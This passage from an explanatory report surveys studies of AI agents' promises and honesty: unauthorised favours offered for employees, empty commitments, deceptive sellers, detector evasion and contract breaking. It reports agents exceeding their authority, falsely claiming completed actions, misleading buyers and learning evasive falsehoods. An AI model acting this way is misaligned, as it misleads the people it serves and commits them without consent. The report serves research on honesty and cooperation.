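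*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company chat in which personal agents assign employees to projects. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to take different projects. One project is with Bob, whom both want to avoid because of past harassment. Their agents are supposed to keep this reason private, but another agent keeps asking them to explain their preferences. An agent could try to get the other project for its employee by offering a favour, without lying or revealing the reason.

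Of 180 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 31 offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work or handing over a project, or simply said "I owe you one". The employees who would have to honour these offers had not authorised them.

| Model | Agents that offered a favour |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 20 |
| Six other models combined | 11 of 120 |

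The offers almost never changed the outcome. The other agent mentioned an offer among its reasons for taking the project with Bob in only one run. Few offers depended on the agent taking that project, and Claude Opus 5 mostly promised help "regardless of who ends up on the ticket".

Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 81 offers that Qwen3.8-flash made in a larger set of 60 runs. They found four main motives:

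- **Consolation (24 offers).** The agent refuses the project with Bob and offers help to whoever has to take it.
- **Strategy (23).** The agent considers what it could offer to make the other employee give way.
- **Rhetoric (20).** The agent writes something like "I'll owe you for this one" without any reasoning about the favour.
- **Gratitude (9).** The other agent has already given up its claim, and the agent thanks it by promising a future favour.

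The remaining five offers fitted none of these. So, at least in this model, fewer than a third of the offers were clearly attempts to gain something. Claude Opus 5 made more offers in the main experiment, but its full reasoning is not available, so its motives may differ.

Unlike the promises discussed so far, these offers commit a person instead of the agent itself. None of them is broken, because the simulation ends the same morning, before any favour falls due. Carol might be happy to help, but the agents post from their employees' own accounts, so if she refused, it would look to Alice as though Carol had made the promise herself and broken it.

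The agents had conflicting instructions. The employees told them not to wait for approval and to choose "the most reasonable option" when something was unclear, but the system prompt prohibited them from committing an employee to anything "without knowing where they stand". One agent noticed that its offer was a commitment on Carol's behalf and judged it "modest, within reason".

An agent may also promise something that its employee cannot provide. In one run with stricter confidentiality instructions, Carol's agent promised to bring Alice into meetings of the company's steering group, although Carol was not a member. It briefly considered whether this was possible, then assumed that Carol could invite a guest. Alice's agent accepted. Carol's agent later told Carol that the offer had persuaded Alice to give up the project, and asked her to "ratify or claw back" the promise.

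### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to act until the user writes again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an *empty commitment* as a promise of later action that the agent's tools and software cannot carry out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, may not be running at the promised time, or may have no way to arrange a promised call from a colleague. Whether a promise is empty is therefore settled when the agent makes it.

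The researchers gave four small open models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. Without tools, the models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The program that labelled the replies was somewhat too strict, but after a correction based on human checks, the rate was still at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, although it also judged its own answers.

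Telling an agent what it can and cannot do helps separate ignorance from other causes of failure. When the researchers told the small models that they could not act between messages, the failure rate fell to 25.0%, so ignorance of their limits explains a large part of the problem. The remaining failures need not be strategic, since disappointing the user gave the models no obvious advantage.

The same kind of information did not reduce failures when the models had a scheduling tool. The models never used the tool for 7.6% of the promises that required it, even though they could have kept these promises. These are failures to carry out a promise, like the missing code in Khatua and colleagues' experiment.

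The timing and conditions of a favour can help show whether it was offered as bait. One offered out of gratitude, after the other side has already given way, cannot have been. A stronger test would be to tell an agent that its employee will refuse any extra work. If the agent still offered her help in exchange for the better project, it would be promising something it had good reason to think she would not do.

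A reward for completing the task could plausibly encourage both unauthorised favours and empty commitments. If a staffing agent's score depends only on whether its employee gets the right project by ten o'clock, promising a favour to persuade a colleague doesn't lower that score. Scoring a sales agent when the customer signs creates the same problem. But the favours in Taraz and colleagues' experiment persuaded almost nobody, so training would have had little to reinforce unless the partners gave way more readily.

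A chatbot could have a similar incentive to promise reminders it can't send. Someone who rates a reply as soon as it arrives may prefer "I'll remind you tomorrow" to an honest refusal, because the promise has not failed yet. Tang and colleagues did not test this, and GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate suggests that training does not always produce the habit.

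## Training and rules meant to keep agents to their word

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude from their bargaining experiments that negotiators trained to maximize profit will need different rewards, honesty constraints or training against deception before anyone deploys them. The alternative is to leave the agents as they are and change the rules they negotiate under, for example by letting them sign contracts or see one another's records.

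To keep an agent to its word, training or rules must reduce what it gains by breaking its word, make a breach more likely to be noticed, increase the later penalty, or limit its ability to break its word. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents and agents trained with Advantage Alignment increase the later penalty by retaliating against a partner that cheats.

### Scoring a seller by what the buyer believes

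A developer who wants to penalise deception in training first needs a way to measure it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener away from the truth. In their main game, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows five facts about it, such as whether it has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before and after the conversation. The score, which the researchers call *belief misalignment*, is

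(wrong beliefs at the end − wrong beliefs at the start) / number of seller's messages.

If the buyer starts with three wrong beliefs and has four after five messages, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. If the buyer ends with only one wrong belief, the score is −0.4. The score can rise when a seller misleads by leaving something out, which a count of false statements would miss. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated more strongly with this score (0.79) than with four other measures (0.58 to 0.74).

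The estimates of what the listener believes can be wrong, however, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A charity worker avoids the charity's weak points without saying anything false, and the conversation gets a high score. But according to the published estimates, the donor already held the flattering false beliefs before the conversation began. The score rose because the donor was then estimated to believe, wrongly, that the charity's costs were high and that it would not build a community kitchen in Kenya. Neither belief helped the charity, and the worker had truthfully described the kitchen at length.

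### Training against deception

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in the house game. Their methods included PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and KTO (which learns from examples marked as good or bad). They rescaled the deception scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Task reward | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
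| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced the deception score by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version, or by about 74% compared with the base model it started from. The raw score can be negative, so these percentages also depend on how the researchers rescaled it, and a 77.6% reduction doesn't mean that the seller told 77.6% fewer lies.

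The task reward fell by about a quarter, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in task performance. This may be because the reinforcement learning itself made the sellers less persuasive, not because they became more honest. The version trained with KTO only for task reward lost just as much reward, and the model that imitated filtered conversations became less deceptive without losing any.

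The PPO version was apparently trained only to lower the deception score. Its result therefore shows that training can reduce deception, but not that a penalty would still work when deception is profitable. The KTO version trained for both goals is closer to that case, and its deception score fell only to 0.29.

This training reduces what an agent gains by misleading someone, much like the penalty *f* on broken promises in the earlier calculation. But it covers only facts about a house, which are fixed before the seller speaks, whereas whether a promise is kept depends on what the agent does later. One could adapt the measure to promises by estimating what the partner expects the agent to do and comparing that with what it does. The adapted measure would be close to the guilt that Charness and Dufwenberg describe.

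An agent could lower such a score by keeping its promises or by openly announcing that it will defect. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents became honest in the second way. They kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped saying they would order the cheap one. Training for honesty can therefore make an agent's words more reliable without making it cooperate.

### A penalty that silenced the seller

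A penalty for lying applies only to the lies that a detector finds. *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that shows how much this matters. A seller offered apples, bananas and oranges to a buyer who did not know the quality of the fruit. During reinforcement learning, the seller earned 1 point if the buyer chose the fruit worth most to the seller, counting both profit and the buyer's satisfaction. A simple program checked claims that a fruit was the best or the worst against the true quality, and deducted 2 points if it found a false one. A detected lie that secured the ideal sale therefore scored −1, the same as no sale.

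The researchers tested ten saved copies of the seller from different stages of training, each in 423 negotiations. Without the penalty, the program found 409 best-or-worst claims across the ten copies, of which 131 were false. With the penalty, it found four, of which two were false. The penalty removed nearly all the false claims, but also nearly all of the 278 true ones. Some copies never used the words "the best".

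A likely reason is that the seller had not learned to tell true claims from false ones. About a third of its claims were false, so it lost about 0.64 points per claim on average, and avoiding the phrase was an easy way to stop losing points. Liao and colleagues tried halving the deduction and, separately, adding a bonus of 0.5 points for such claims. In both cases, some copies of the seller stayed silent while others started making false claims again.

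The high penalty on broken promises in the climate simulation had a similar effect, because countries kept their word by promising little. An agent might also switch to vaguer promises, such as "I'll do what I can for you in the south", which raise the partner's hopes but are hard to check against a move. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 points was enough if every breach was punished. If vague wording let nine out of ten breaches go unpunished, the penalty would have to be 20 points.

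Models have shown such evasion when making factual claims. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), models trained with a lie detector sometimes learned to give false answers in evasive language, which the detector was less likely to flag. The paper recommends accurate detectors and training that keeps the model close to an honest reference model. No published study appears to have tested whether penalizing broken promises makes an agent's promises vaguer. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure might catch some vague promises because it is based on the listener's beliefs instead of the wording, but they acknowledge that it may miss strategic ambiguity.

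A detector can also help the listener directly. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Diplomacy that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It works out which moves a message proposes, estimates what each side would gain from them, and combines this with features of the text. It raised fewer false alarms than a language model, which flagged many truthful messages as deceptive. Warning listeners before they act makes them less likely to believe a false promise, which reduces what the speaker can gain by making one.

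### Four ways to change the game

Training protects people only from agents whose developers choose to use it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, instead tested rules that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. They used four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with 0.
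- **Public goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers choose prices, and the one with the lower price gets a bonus.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money, while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times.

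Without special rules, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The table shows the average payoff under each rule, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps.

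| Rule | What it changes | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | – | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | Later cost of defecting | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's recent rounds | Chance that later partners notice | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also showing the rounds of the partner's earlier partners | Chance that later partners notice | 0.23 | – |
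| Mediator | Freedom to defect | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Gain from defecting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When the game was repeated, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. By the earlier calculation, a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma if that chance is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this plan, an agent whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. Once the agent has delegated, it can no longer defect.

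A contract specifies payments between players that depend on what they do. Suppose a player who defects has to pay the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating also earns 2 because of the payment, while defecting earns 1. Each player can still defect but no longer gains by it.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on them. One good proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, which partly explains why contracts did better before selection. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

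Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome to expect. The differences in the table come from how these particular models behaved.

The simulated selection is encouraging, because under these rules the models that earned the most for themselves also cooperated. But the selection did not change the models themselves, and an agent trained within such a game might find a contract loophole that none of these six models looked for.

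CoopEval measures cooperation, not whether agents keep promises. Once the players accept a contract, the program makes the payments automatically, so nobody can refuse to pay. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding talk because defecting remains the better choice in these games whatever the players say.

### Why reputation gave mixed results

Reputation was the weakest rule in CoopEval, although letting future partners see what an agent has done should discourage cheating. Apart from the Gemini versions, the models chose the selfish move in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The models also failed to reward good behaviour, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

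This kind of punishment can damage the punisher's own reputation. If an agent defects against a known cheat, its next partner may see only that it defected. Showing the records of earlier partners should let the next partner see whom the agent was punishing, but the models did worse with this extra information, perhaps because they handled the longer histories poorly.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had much better results with a different design in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents based on GPT-4o mini, some selfish and some more public-spirited, met in pairs over many rounds. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It could pass on gossip, and it decided whether to stay connected to the partner for future meetings.

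One of their three games included a real promise. A trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee then either divided it as agreed or kept more. The other games were a prisoner's dilemma and a voluntary energy-saving programme. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

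| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation and gossip** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Reputation only** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip only** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation accounted for most of the effect, and gossip added little. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it did little to warn agents about cheats. The investment figures are success rates and may also count offers that investors turned down, so they don't directly measure how often trustees kept their promises.

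Letting agents choose their partners may explain much of the difference from CoopEval, where the program paired agents at random. An agent that can avoid a cheat doesn't have to harm its own record by defecting to punish it. The cheat also loses future business, so breaking a promise hurts it more later on. But Ren and colleagues did not test reputations with random partners, so we can't tell from their results how much choosing partners mattered. They also used a different model, included some public-spirited agents, and had agents write about their own reputations, which may have encouraged good behaviour.

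A reputation is useful only if it stays with the agent. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect. A company could retire an agent with a bad record and send out the same model under a new name. A marketplace could prevent this by attaching the record to the company instead.

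### Agreements that agents can still break

Wyse and colleagues compared non-binding promises with contracts that a program enforces. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. In one version, an agent can promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's later moves, but it can refuse when the time comes. It may also have run out of chips by then, so a broken promise isn't always deliberate.

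With an enforced contract, the program transfers the chip as soon as the partner makes the agreed move, so an agent cannot choose to break the agreement. An agent scores zero for the whole game if it has no chip left to give. In another version, the contract stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model rereads the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covers that move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could lead to better joint results than ordinary trading.

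Enforcement is easy here because the program controls the chips and sees every move. It is harder when an agent promises good food or careful work. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, during which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. Nothing forces either side to comply, so the contract is an exchange of promises as this report uses the term.

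Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of games, and making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop them. Prompts that told agents not to break agreements, or described institutional incentives against doing so, reduced this to 2.8–13.1% without any further training.

Unless prompted, agents also wrote contracts without clauses about what should happen if something went wrong. A program that strictly enforced such a contract could punish a supplier whose goods had spoiled as severely as one that had kept the money. This would be much like punishing the seller in the first section whose road had flooded.

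The agents that broke fewer contracts also earned significantly less. Some of the profit they gave up would have come from cheating partners that kept their side of the contract. A developer who judges agents only by profit would consider these agents worse, and further training on profit could lead them to break more contracts again.
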